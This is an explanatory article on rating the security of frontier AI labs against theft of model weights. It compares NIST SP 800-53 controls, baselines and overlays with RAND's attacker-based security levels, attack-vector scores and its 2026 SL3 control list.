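# Rating the security of frontier AI labs with federal control catalogs

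## Control catalogs and security levels

A security rating of a frontier AI lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, is an estimate of how well the lab protects those models against theft. Some analysts check the lab against security measures from standards that the US government wrote for its own computer systems. Others ask which attackers the lab could withstand, from an amateur working alone to the intelligence service of a major power. Since 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, and several other groups have combined the two approaches by defining levels of protection according to the attacker and listing security measures for each level.

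A thief would want the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights hold all of the model's abilities. A lab stores them as files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model. A state has good reason to steal them, because a copy would spare it most of the chips, electricity and research that went into the original. Its engineers could retrain the copy to remove the refusals that the lab built in, and could use it for military or intelligence work on machines that the lab cannot monitor or switch off. The loss is also permanent, unlike many breaches, because the lab cannot recall a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password.

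### The structure of SP 800-53

The federal lists behind the first kind of rating come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards. A control is one stated security measure, such as requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights. SP 800-53 is a control catalog, a general list of controls from which organisations select. Federal agencies must implement a minimum set of them. Private organisations, including AI labs, may use the catalog voluntarily unless a contract obliges them to do more.

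NIST sorts the controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code. They include access control (AC), personnel security (PS), system and communications protection (SC), and supply chain risk management (SR), which NIST added as a family in the 2020 revision. Other families cover physical protection and incident response. Contingency planning and the handling of personal data also have families, though they have little to do with preventing theft.

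Each entry in a family has a numbered statement of the measure, sometimes in lettered parts, followed by an explanatory discussion and cross-references to related controls. Many entries also list enhancements, which are numbered additions that strengthen or extend the base control. For example, AC-2 covers managing user accounts, and its twelfth enhancement, AC-2(12), adds monitoring of accounts for atypical use.

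Many controls also contain blanks, which NIST calls organisation-defined parameters. The organisation fills some of these with its own value. SC-10, for example, requires it to end a network connection after a period of inactivity, and it decides how long that period is. For other blanks, it chooses from listed options, as in SC-12(2), on managing encryption keys, where the options are technology validated under a federal standard and technology approved by the National Security Agency. Some blanks determine much of what a control requires. SI-4 requires an organisation to monitor its systems for attacks, but the organisation defines the monitoring objectives and the techniques for spotting unauthorised use.

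NIST's companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020), states that once an organisation fills in a blank in a control, the value becomes a permanent part of that control and the organisation records it in its security plan. Laws, policies or industry practice may prescribe the value; otherwise the organisation chooses it.

### One control taken apart: flaw remediation

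SI-2, flaw remediation, is the control on repairing software flaws. (NIST has written it SI-02 since 2023; the control is the same.) FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* reprints the current text. FedRAMP is the federal programme that clears cloud services for use by government agencies. The statement has four parts:

- **Part a:** identify, report and correct system flaws.
- **Part b:** test updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them.
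- **Part c:** install security-relevant updates within an "organization-defined time period" of their release.
- **Part d:** make flaw remediation part of the organisation's configuration management, the process by which it tracks and approves changes to its systems.

The duties are fixed. An organisation that never tests its patches fails part b, and one that installs them haphazardly, with no record, fails part d. But each organisation sets its own deadline in part c, so a lab that patches within two days and one that allows itself ninety can both satisfy the control, provided each wrote down its deadline and met it.

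NIST's accompanying discussion suggests what to consider when choosing the period but sets no upper limit. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SI-2 Flaw Remediation* reproduces an older wording, which allows the period to vary with the security category of the system or the criticality of the update. Truyo's *SI.L1-3.14.1*, guidance for defence contractors, adds that some repairs need more testing than others. Both are sensible reasons for having no single deadline, since a patch for a trivial bug can wait and a hasty patch can break the system.

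A less obvious gap is that part c's deadline runs from the release of an update, so it does not cover a zero-day, a flaw that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Part a still applies, and according to the discussion text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-2 Mappings*, it extends to flaws that the organisation discovers through assessments, monitoring or incident handling. But part a has no deadline, and nobody can correct a flaw that only the attacker has found. Against such flaws, a defender has to rely on other controls that detect intruders or limit what they can reach.

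The enhancements leave more blanks for the organisation to fill in. SI-2(2) requires the organisation to check automatically whether its components have the relevant updates installed, but lets it choose the mechanism and frequency. In August 2025, NIST revised the catalog in response to an executive order on cybersecurity, to give more guidance on deploying patches securely. It added an enhancement to SI-2 and rewrote the control's discussion, but left the deadline in part c blank.

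### How an organisation picks a baseline

No organisation implements the whole catalog, so SP 800-53B offers three security baselines, which are preselected sets of controls meant as starting points for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. (A fourth baseline, for privacy, applies separately.) Impact means the harm that would follow if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, if outsiders read its information, altered it, or made it unusable. The organisation rates the impact of each kind of loss as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating determines the baseline for the whole system. NIST calls this rule the high water mark.

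If a cluster of servers stores the weights of a frontier model and their theft would be catastrophic, the cluster's confidentiality impact is high. Its availability impact may be low, since the lab might be able to do without it for a day or two. The system is still high-impact, so the lab starts from the high baseline. This procedure doesn't consider who might attack, so a system whose loss would be catastrophic gets the same baseline whether its likely attackers are petty criminals or a foreign intelligence service.

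Because of the high water mark, part of the work of meeting a high baseline goes into keeping the system running, which does not protect the weights from theft. NIST lists the controls and enhancements that serve only one of the three objectives, because an organisation may sometimes scale these back. The list has 39 entries for availability alone, such as those on alternate processing sites, and 10 for confidentiality alone. Most controls serve several objectives, so these proportions are a poor guide to the catalog as a whole.

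cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, a third-party tally of NIST's tables, lists 149 controls in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high, counting each enhancement as one control. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, also counts 287 in the moderate baseline, 138 more than in the low. The baselines date from 2020, and NIST has not changed them since, though it has added controls to the catalog. NIST (2023) selected none of that year's four additions for any baseline, and NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page updated as recently as July 2026, reports no change to the baselines with the August 2025 revision.

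A lab could implement all 370 items in the high baseline and still let a single administrator copy the weights, because none of the three baselines requires approval by two people, which the catalog calls dual authorization and lists as AC-3(2). The baselines also leave out every other enhancement of AC-3, the control on enforcing access rules. AC-4 governs where information may flow, so it matters to a lab trying to keep a very large file inside its network. It has 30 enhancements in force, among them one-way transfer mechanisms, but the high baseline includes only one of the 30.

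NIST lists the assumptions behind its baselines, for instance that systems are networked and have many users, and the conditions that the baselines do not address. These conditions include insider threats, classified information, and advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers who work their way into a network and stay there. NIST expects that an organisation facing any of these conditions will probably need additional controls from the catalog. All of them except classified information plausibly apply to a frontier lab. So, on NIST's own account, a lab that has met the high baseline has probably not done enough to protect itself against a state.

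### Tailoring, overlays and coverage

The organisation considers threats after choosing a baseline, when it tailors the controls. It fills in the parameters, drops controls that do not apply, and adds others based on its own risk assessment. It may also substitute a compensating control, a different measure that gives comparable protection. For example, a small organisation that cannot divide sensitive duties among several people might audit its staff more often instead. NIST forbids arbitrary removals and requires a documented reason for each one. Two organisations that follow these rules can still start from the same baseline and end with rather different lists.

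When many organisations share a problem, they can do this work once and publish the result as an overlay, a set of additions and changes to a baseline for one kind of system. An overlay can also supply the parameter values that the catalog leaves blank. NIST's examples include overlays for industrial control systems and cloud services, and it also suggests overlays for types of threat, such as insiders and advanced persistent threats. An overlay can therefore start from a type of attacker, but someone has to write it and justify the choice of controls.

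Control coverage is the share of required controls that an organisation has implemented. A lab that has implemented 333 of the 370 items in the high baseline has 90 percent coverage. The figure depends on what counts as required, which tailoring can change, and on how assessors judge each control. Assessors have traditionally marked each one as satisfied or not satisfied. NIST points out a weakness in this approach, because protection usually comes from several controls that reinforce one another, and the failure of one may or may not undermine the group.

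### The other federal lists

Several other lists that appear in discussions of AI security are related standards more than rival ones. SP 800-171 is NIST's list for contractors and other outside organisations that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. SP 800-172 adds stricter requirements to that list. The Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that its contractors comply. Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) covers national security systems, which fall outside the ordinary federal rules. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) describes that instruction as a companion to SP 800-53 and SP 800-53B. Impact Level 6 is the Defense Department's category for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret.

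| List | Systems it is for | Relation to SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-171 | Contractors' systems with controlled unclassified information | Requirements adapted from the moderate baseline |
| SP 800-172 | The same, for critical programmes and high-value assets | Additions to SP 800-171, aimed at advanced persistent threats |
| CMMC | Defense Department contractors | Checks on SP 800-171; the top level adds parts of SP 800-172 |
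| FedRAMP High | Cloud services with high-impact unclassified federal data | The high baseline plus FedRAMP's own rules |
| CNSSI 1253 | National security systems | Separate baselines from the same catalog |
| Impact Level 6 | Cloud services with information up to Secret | A FedRAMP baseline plus defence and classified-information requirements |

The flaw-remediation control, SI-2, shows how other catalogs reuse and alter a control's wording. The third revision of SP 800-171, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.14.01*, keeps parts a and c of SI-2, including the blank deadline, and omits parts b and d. The second revision asked only that contractors correct flaws "in a timely manner". The corresponding CMMC practice takes its number, 3.14.1, from SP 800-171. FedRAMP reprints all of SI-2 with the deadline still blank and directs cloud providers to its separate rules on detecting and responding to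 vulnerabilities.

The lists are not interchangeable, even though they share a source. NIST publishes tables that match SP 800-53 to other frameworks, but warns readers not to infer equivalence from them, because the matches are not always one-to-one and can rest on subjective judgement. For example, an organisation can meet the SP 800-171 requirement on flaws without meeting SI-2, which also requires testing updates before installing them.

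Unlike most of these lists, SP 800-172 was written with a capable attacker in mind, but a contractor still complies with it by implementing the listed requirements. RAND instead defines each of its five security levels by the attackers that a lab should be able to thwart, and the lab has to work out which measures would be enough.

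## How RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) introduced the five levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* and suggested security measures for each. Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, ran Pattern Labs, an AI security company. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published voluntary policies that tied a model's safeguards to the danger it posed. Such policies often named the attackers that a lab's security should stop, but did not yet specify which measures would stop them. The authors wanted to help identify those measures and to give labs and policymakers a common vocabulary.

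RAND's 2024 report considers only the theft, copying or imitation of the weights of large language models and similar systems. It excludes sabotage and outages, which NIST's baselines cover, and the theft of training data and source code. The report argues that weights are easier to guard than a lab's ideas because the files run to terabytes and few people need to read them in full. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, by contrast.

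### Five classes of attacking operation

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, though the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had worked at such companies earlier. The others were six government national security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. The researchers also drew on academic papers, government documents and news reports of past attacks. They caution that not every expert supported every recommendation.

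With help from experts, RAND's researchers first sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and access behind each one.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers |
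| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | Routine operations of intelligence agencies |
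| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can run operations in several classes. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation, so a lab that can stop a state's routine operation may still have little chance against a top-priority one.

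RAND acknowledges that a single scale is a simplification. OC3 is the most awkward class because it combines ten-person criminal teams with lab employees who have few resources. RAND groups them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures overlap only partly.

### Attack vectors and their scores

The report then listed 38 attack vectors, the distinct ways an attacker can get closer to the weights. The authors included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. They included a few without public evidence, either because several experts said that secret cases existed or because most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work. Even some of the more dramatic vectors have precedents. Attackers disguised as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank's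 London office, and soldiers forced their way into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup.

The table gives one example from each of the nine categories, with its scores.

| Category | Vectors | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that already has a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
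| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Building a hidden way in to its algorithms or products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Finding existing flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
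| Physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising services and equipment that the lab uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Each number is a feasibility score, an estimate of the chance that one operation of that class would succeed with that vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The estimate accounts for whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

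An attack counts as successful if it directly brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so the 5 for bribery at OC5 does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a frontier model. The authors also assume that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1. If the vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assume that the victim has it. Where a class contains many kinds of attacker, the score describes the one best suited to the attack. The scores are the authors' 2024 judgements of the dangers a poorly defended company faces from each class.

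The experts gave initial estimates, commented on the tentative scores that RAND compiled from them, and then discussed the scores in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND overruled an expert only when the evidence contradicted the claim, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers who had already carried it out. Some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are not arithmetic averages, and RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion. A one-point difference between two vectors therefore usually means little, except that the difference between 1 and 2 helps determine where RAND places a security measure.

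### From scores to measures

Each security level corresponds to the class of operation with the same number, so SL3 should stop OC3. A measure against an attack vector belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. RAND in effect treats a score of 1 as infeasible, although the score covers attacks with up to a 20 percent chance of success. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the odds that one will succeed. Five independent attempts, each with a 15 percent chance, would have about a 56 percent chance of at least one success.

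Applied to all 38 vectors, the rule requires measures against ten at SL1, five more at SL2, 14 more at SL3 and eight more at SL4. The remaining vector, military takeover, first scores above 1 at OC5. Nine vectors are therefore feasible only for states, although the figure is eight in the report's text and about a dozen in its summary.

In a side-channel attack, someone works out secret information from a machine's heat, sound, radio emissions or power use. In one experiment that RAND (2024) cites, researchers recovered decryption keys from outside the room with equipment costing about $3,000. Many experts think this method is too slow to extract a whole model, because the files are huge. But an attacker could use a recovered key to unlock an encrypted copy obtained by other means.

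The scores for side-channel attacks are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, so under the rule the measures against them start at SL4. At that level, a device that stores or uses the weights may not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. RAND adds that a cloud service meets this requirement only if it gives the lab's hardware at least its own room. At SL5, the lab must also add noise and delays to the protected environment's outside connections. The model's computing time must not depend on the values of its weights, since an attacker could otherwise learn about them by timing the model's answers.

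The rule explains why measures against side-channel attacks start at SL4, but not why added noise can wait until SL5. RAND settled such questions by consulting the experts repeatedly, a step the report describes as adapting to feedback more than following a strict formula. The start at SL4 is also less certain than it looks, because side-channel attacks were among the vectors on which the experts differed most. If their combined estimate for OC4 had been 1, the rule would have moved the first measures to SL5.

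Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5, so the measures against it start at SL3. They include background checks for all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, and training in recognising and reporting suspicious behaviour. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lab could therefore meet SL2 in full and still be easy to steal from with one employee's help.

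Some measures appear later than the rule suggests. Extortion has the same scores as bribery, yet RAND does not ask for physical protection of executives and of staff who handle sensitive material until SL5. The SL5 benchmark adds 17 measures to those of SL4, although only one more vector becomes feasible at OC5. Most of SL5 therefore rests on the experts' judgement of how much stronger the defences must be against the same kinds of attack.

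### The levels and their benchmarks

RAND defines each security level by outcome, meaning the operations that a system can thwart. A separate benchmark for each level lists the minimum measures that RAND estimates such a system needs. Each benchmark includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should thwart | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor login, encrypted weights, a log of who accessed them |
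| SL2 | Most opportunistic efforts by professionals | Weights kept only on servers, an outside security review, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Weights on physically separate equipment, specialised hardware at every outside connection |
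| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Complete network isolation or purpose-built secure devices, armed guards, no one allowed to work on the system alone |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" thwart the operations specified for its level, but RAND says only that someone "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5.

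SL3 changes daily work at a lab more than the levels below it because even authorised staff can no longer read the weights directly. They may work through functions that the security team has reviewed, run their own code in an environment that limits how much data can leave, or use an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. The review has to be thorough because someone could call a function that returns a single weight repeatedly until they had the whole model. RAND notes that many existing workflows fit none of these options, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings.

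The SL3 benchmark also prevents a single administrator from copying the weights, which NIST's high baseline does not do. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve any full authorised copy. RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies. Changes to sensitive code need at least two approvals, and staff must be unable to bypass that requirement.

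At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. One of the level's main measures is confidential computing, in which a protected part of a chip decrypts the weights, runs only approved code and releases only the model's response. The versions for AI chips that existed in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks, and RAND doubted that they were ready for commercial use. RAND included the measure anyway because the experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important.

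For SL5, a lab would keep the weights either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant machine that uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. RAND's researchers knew of no such device for AI models. They wrote that achieving SL5 was not possible at the time, that some of the work might take about five years, and that labs would probably need help from the national security community.

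### Where the federal standards enter

The benchmarks refer to several federal documents. From SL1 to SL4, RAND asks for successive stages of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's maturity model for "zero trust" networks, where no user or device is trusted by default. SL2 adds NIST's guidelines for secure software development. The larger security standards appear only at SL3 to SL5.

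At SL3, the lab implements the measures in SP 800-171, the list for contractors, or equivalent ones. If the benchmark for a lower level already includes a measure as strict as one in SP 800-171, the lab needs that measure at the lower level. RAND also asks for the future requirements of CMMC Level 3, which the Defense Department was still writing when the report appeared. It asks the lab to adopt only CMMC's security measures, not to undergo the assessment that contractors face.

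RAND lists FedRAMP High, the cloud standard, under risk and security assessments starting at SL4. The lab implements controls commensurate with FedRAMP High but does not have to obtain the certification.

At SL5, any system that stores or can access the weights needs protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), a category of highly classified intelligence. RAND points to the published specifications for the secure rooms where officials handle this material, and tells labs to consult the relevant government bodies for the rest. It does not require government accreditation. An outside analyst would have trouble judging whether a lab meets this requirement, because the published document covers only some of the specifications.

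These placements do not match the attackers each standard is meant to address. The Defense Department designed CMMC Level 3 to protect contractors from advanced persistent threats, including state hackers, but RAND expected it to be useful against persistent non-state attackers. FedRAMP High builds on NIST's high baseline, which does not address advanced persistent threats, yet RAND placed it at SL4, the level meant to stop routine state operations. The entry gives no reason for this choice. Each standard is one item in a long benchmark, so a lab that has implemented FedRAMP High has met only one of SL4's requirements.

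RAND sorted its security measures into its own categories, such as weight security, personnel security, and security assurance and testing, because it thought AI-specific categories would be clearer. It then matched these to version 1.1 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide that groups security outcomes under broad functions such as Identify and Protect. RAND did not select its measures from SP 800-53, but the benchmarks draw on it indirectly, through SP 800-171 and FedRAMP High. RAND did not publish a list of NIST controls until 2026.

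The match to the Cybersecurity Framework is also rough. RAND attaches one code to each group of measures, and the codes sometimes change between levels. For example, the physical security of the weights is coded as data security at SL1 and SL2 but as asset management from SL3 upwards. The codes help readers who know the framework navigate the report, but nobody could use them to translate a benchmark into a list of controls.

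### Reasons for fixed levels, and their limits

RAND defined fixed levels, although general frameworks, including the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, had moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements. Nevo and colleagues accept that this flexibility makes it easier to fit security to an organisation's needs, but they warn that two organisations worried about the same attackers can reach very different conclusions about what would stop them. That may be acceptable when a company risks mainly its own money, but they argue that the company's own judgement of adequate security is not enough when other people would suffer from the theft of a model.

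NIST's control on repairing software flaws leaves the deadline for each organisation to fill in, which is the kind of freedom that worries RAND. RAND's benchmarks suggest numbers for that deadline and for many similar values. The report also cites narrower standards, such as those for industrial control systems and cryptographic devices, which can be specific because the systems they cover have much in common. It warns that an organisation can follow a flexible framework faithfully and remain insecure, and that a prescriptive framework can lead a security team to focus on the list instead of its own weak points.

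For that reason, they describe the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". They meant the benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions without overriding them, and expected the benchmarks to need correction over time. In its press release, RAND (2024) likewise called them guidelines and not requirements. A separate RAND study of compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power and health care found that a working regime also needs capable institutions, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks provide none of these. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the method to the research ideas behind AI models, also has five levels, with 44 attack vectors, and similarly calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive".

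*Securing AI Model Weights* says that a lab can use the benchmarks to judge whether it roughly meets a level. The report treats negative results as the most reliable. A lab that consistently falls short of a benchmark may not be secure against the attackers that level is meant to stop, unless it reaches the same goals by slightly different means. A lab that has every measure could still be open to theft, because attackers have many independent routes to the weights and need only one. Extra spending on software defences does not make up for an unguarded door or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server.

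### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of SL3, with some wanting slightly more security and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. One extreme view was that the SL3 benchmark would already be enough against every attacker, including the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If so, the two highest benchmarks impose large costs for little benefit. The opposite view was that no system could ever seriously hinder such an operation, which would mean that no lab can reach SL5.

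The most controversial measures at these levels were those that would slow down research, make collaboration harder or change a lab's culture. For example, some experts insisted that a lab could not secure its weights without drastically cutting the number of people authorised to access them, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. As a compromise, the report relies more on restricted interfaces, which let people work with a model without being able to copy it. The experts found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a benchmark than on which provided most of the protection. A simple count of implemented measures assumes that each one provides the same amount of protection.

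The feasibility scores show a similar pattern. Opinions converged more for OC1 to OC3 than for the two state classes, and more for ordinary hacking than for espionage, physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers. Secrecy is one likely reason, since many of the national security experts said that the public had never heard of the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about. An estimate based only on published cases would therefore underestimate what states can do.

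The report gives further reasons its scores may be too low. States probably have methods that outside experts have not thought of. They also reuse their tools, so each further attack costs them far less than the tools' development costs would suggest. Most of the analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state that wants to remain unnoticed, so a lab whose own government might use its powers against it would be in a worse position.

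The interviews and workshops could not show whether a lab that met the SL4 benchmark would withstand an OC4 operation. RAND did not test any of the benchmarks against an attack, and it could not have tested the SL5 benchmark because no lab had built a system at that level.

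## NIST control lists for stopping criminals and insiders

RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3, the level that should stop crime syndicates and insiders, combined RAND's own measures with those of SP 800-171 and the planned requirements of CMMC Level 3, both aimed at government contractors. A later version, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published on 25 August, proposes 262 controls adapted from NIST's full catalog, SP 800-53, to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insider threats. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a lab could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology started the work without a client and paid for it from RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts.

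RAND's summary of the report gives these figures but not the method behind them. It does not name the baseline RAND started from, if there was one, or identify the controls RAND kept, dropped, reworded or added. It also does not put the controls in order, match them to vectors, explain how to assess a lab, or discuss the list's limits.

### The size of the list

The move to SP 800-53 should make ratings easier to compare. Every control in the catalog has a number and standard wording that many auditors already know, so two analysts who check a lab for AC-3(2), dual authorization, are looking for the same thing. RAND said in 2024 that its benchmarks were not a complete standard, but it now describes the SL3 list as a "standardized framework". The catalog leaves some values blank, such as the patching deadline in SI-2, and ratings could still be somewhat less consistent if RAND left each lab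 to fill them in.

RAND's total of 262 is not enough to determine which baseline it started from, if any. If RAND counted each enhancement separately, as the usual tallies of NIST's baselines do, its list is 25 items shorter than the moderate baseline and 108 shorter than the high one. RAND could have taken the moderate baseline and removed controls that only keep systems running, or taken the high baseline and removed more. It could also have started without a baseline, which NIST's rules for overlays allow.

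A list of 262 controls chosen to prevent theft could protect weights better than the much longer high baseline. It could include dual authorization and one-way data transfer while leaving out backup processing sites. But RAND could also have reached 262 by simply trimming the moderate baseline, so the number alone is no evidence that the list is strong.

How realistic the schedule is also depends on where a lab starts. To implement 262 controls in six to 12 months, a lab would have to complete five to ten a week. A lab that already meets the moderate baseline, perhaps because it sells to the government, might have many of them in place, while a lab with few written procedures would have much more to do.

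Some controls are also much harder to implement than others. An administrator can set an automatic logout in minutes, but the restricted interfaces in RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 would require a lab to rebuild some of its research tools. Six months seems ambitious if the new list keeps that requirement in full.

The 31 vectors also do not exactly match the 2024 report, in which RAND scored 38 vectors and judged 29 feasible for criminals and insiders or for weaker attackers. A stricter definition of high feasibility would have produced fewer than 29, so RAND probably added vectors, divided some, or raised some scores. Any of these changes would make a rating under the 2026 list hard to compare with one under the 2024 benchmark, even though both are called SL3.

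### Following a bribe through the catalog

The 2024 report and the catalog together show how a list of controls can address an attack vector, such as a criminal group paying an engineer to copy a model's weights. RAND may have chosen different controls in 2026.

The lab's first chance to stop the theft is staff screening, which the catalog covers in its personnel security family. If the lab discovers that the engineer has become a risk, AC-2(13) requires it to disable the engineer's accounts. myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, an independent listing of the catalog, places this enhancement in the moderate and high baselines.

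If screening misses the problem and the engineer starts opening files outside their usual work, monitoring accounts for atypical use, AC-2(12), could reveal it, but only the high baseline includes that enhancement. When the engineer tries to make a full copy, AC-3(2) would require a second person to approve it, if the lab had added that enhancement to its baseline. SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, gives the lab a last chance to stop the file as it leaves the network, but NIST leaves it out of the moderate baseline.

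In this example, a lab with only the moderate baseline would depend heavily on spotting the engineer before the theft. The high baseline would add a chance of noticing the theft in progress, but it would not require a colleague's approval. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 does require that approval, so translating it faithfully into NIST controls would require controls that are in neither baseline.

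The example also shows why the 262 controls do not divide neatly among the 31 vectors. Account monitoring might expose a hacker with a stolen password as well as a bribed employee, and controls on outgoing data apply to both. A bribed engineer also has more than one route to the weights. Instead of requesting a copy, the engineer might extract them in pieces through a debugging tool, which the approval rule would not cover. A lab could therefore have several controls listed against bribery and still leave one of these routes open.

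### Four ways of using the catalog for AI

RAND is one of several organisations to apply the catalog to AI. NIST is writing its own overlays, and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has published a guide called SAFE-AI. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide for companies that develop broadly capable models. It refers them to existing NIST lists instead of providing a new one.

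| List | What it protects | How it describes the threat |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 controls | Weights of AI models | Organised criminals and insiders, using 31 attack vectors |
| NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI | AI systems in ordinary organisations | Technical attacks, with no class of attacker |
| MITRE's SAFE-AI | Systems that contain AI | Technical attacks and flaws in the supply chain |
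| General-purpose AI profile | Proprietary or unreleased weights | Loss of confidentiality or integrity |

RAND's list is the only one of the four that is tied in its entirety to particular attackers, so an analyst can ask whether a lab that has implemented it would stop a criminal gang or a dishonest employee. A lab that completed one of the other three could claim to have addressed certain techniques or met a general standard, but an analyst could not tell from that claim how skilled or well-funded an attacker the lab could withstand.

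### NIST's overlays

NIST opened its overlay project with a concept paper in August 2025, as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). It renamed the project on 20 October 2026, and the project's web page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. An executive order issued three weeks before the change required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's scope is still much broader than the new name suggests.

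The project has five proposed use cases. Four are for organisations that use AI as a chat assistant, for predictions, or as one or more agents that carry out tasks. The fifth is for developers, so it is the closest to a frontier lab's situation. NIST says the overlays will address components including model weights, training data and configuration settings.

The most detailed draft covers predictive AI. NIST (2026) circulated it as an annotated outline for a workshop in January. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machinery will fail and a system that screens job applicants' résumés. NIST planned to release a fuller draft by June 2026, follow it with volumes on generative AI, developers and agents, and finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In late October, the project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline.

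NIST builds an overlay by first matching the attacks on machine learning in its taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the use case. For this purpose, NIST assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline.

That assumption suits a company that predicts machine failures better than it suits a frontier lab. If the theft of a model would be catastrophic, NIST's procedure puts the system that stores it in the high-impact category, so a lab that applied the overlay to the moderate baseline would be starting from too low a baseline. NIST has asked for alternatives to the assumption and says it intends to revisit it, so the developers' volume may use a different baseline.

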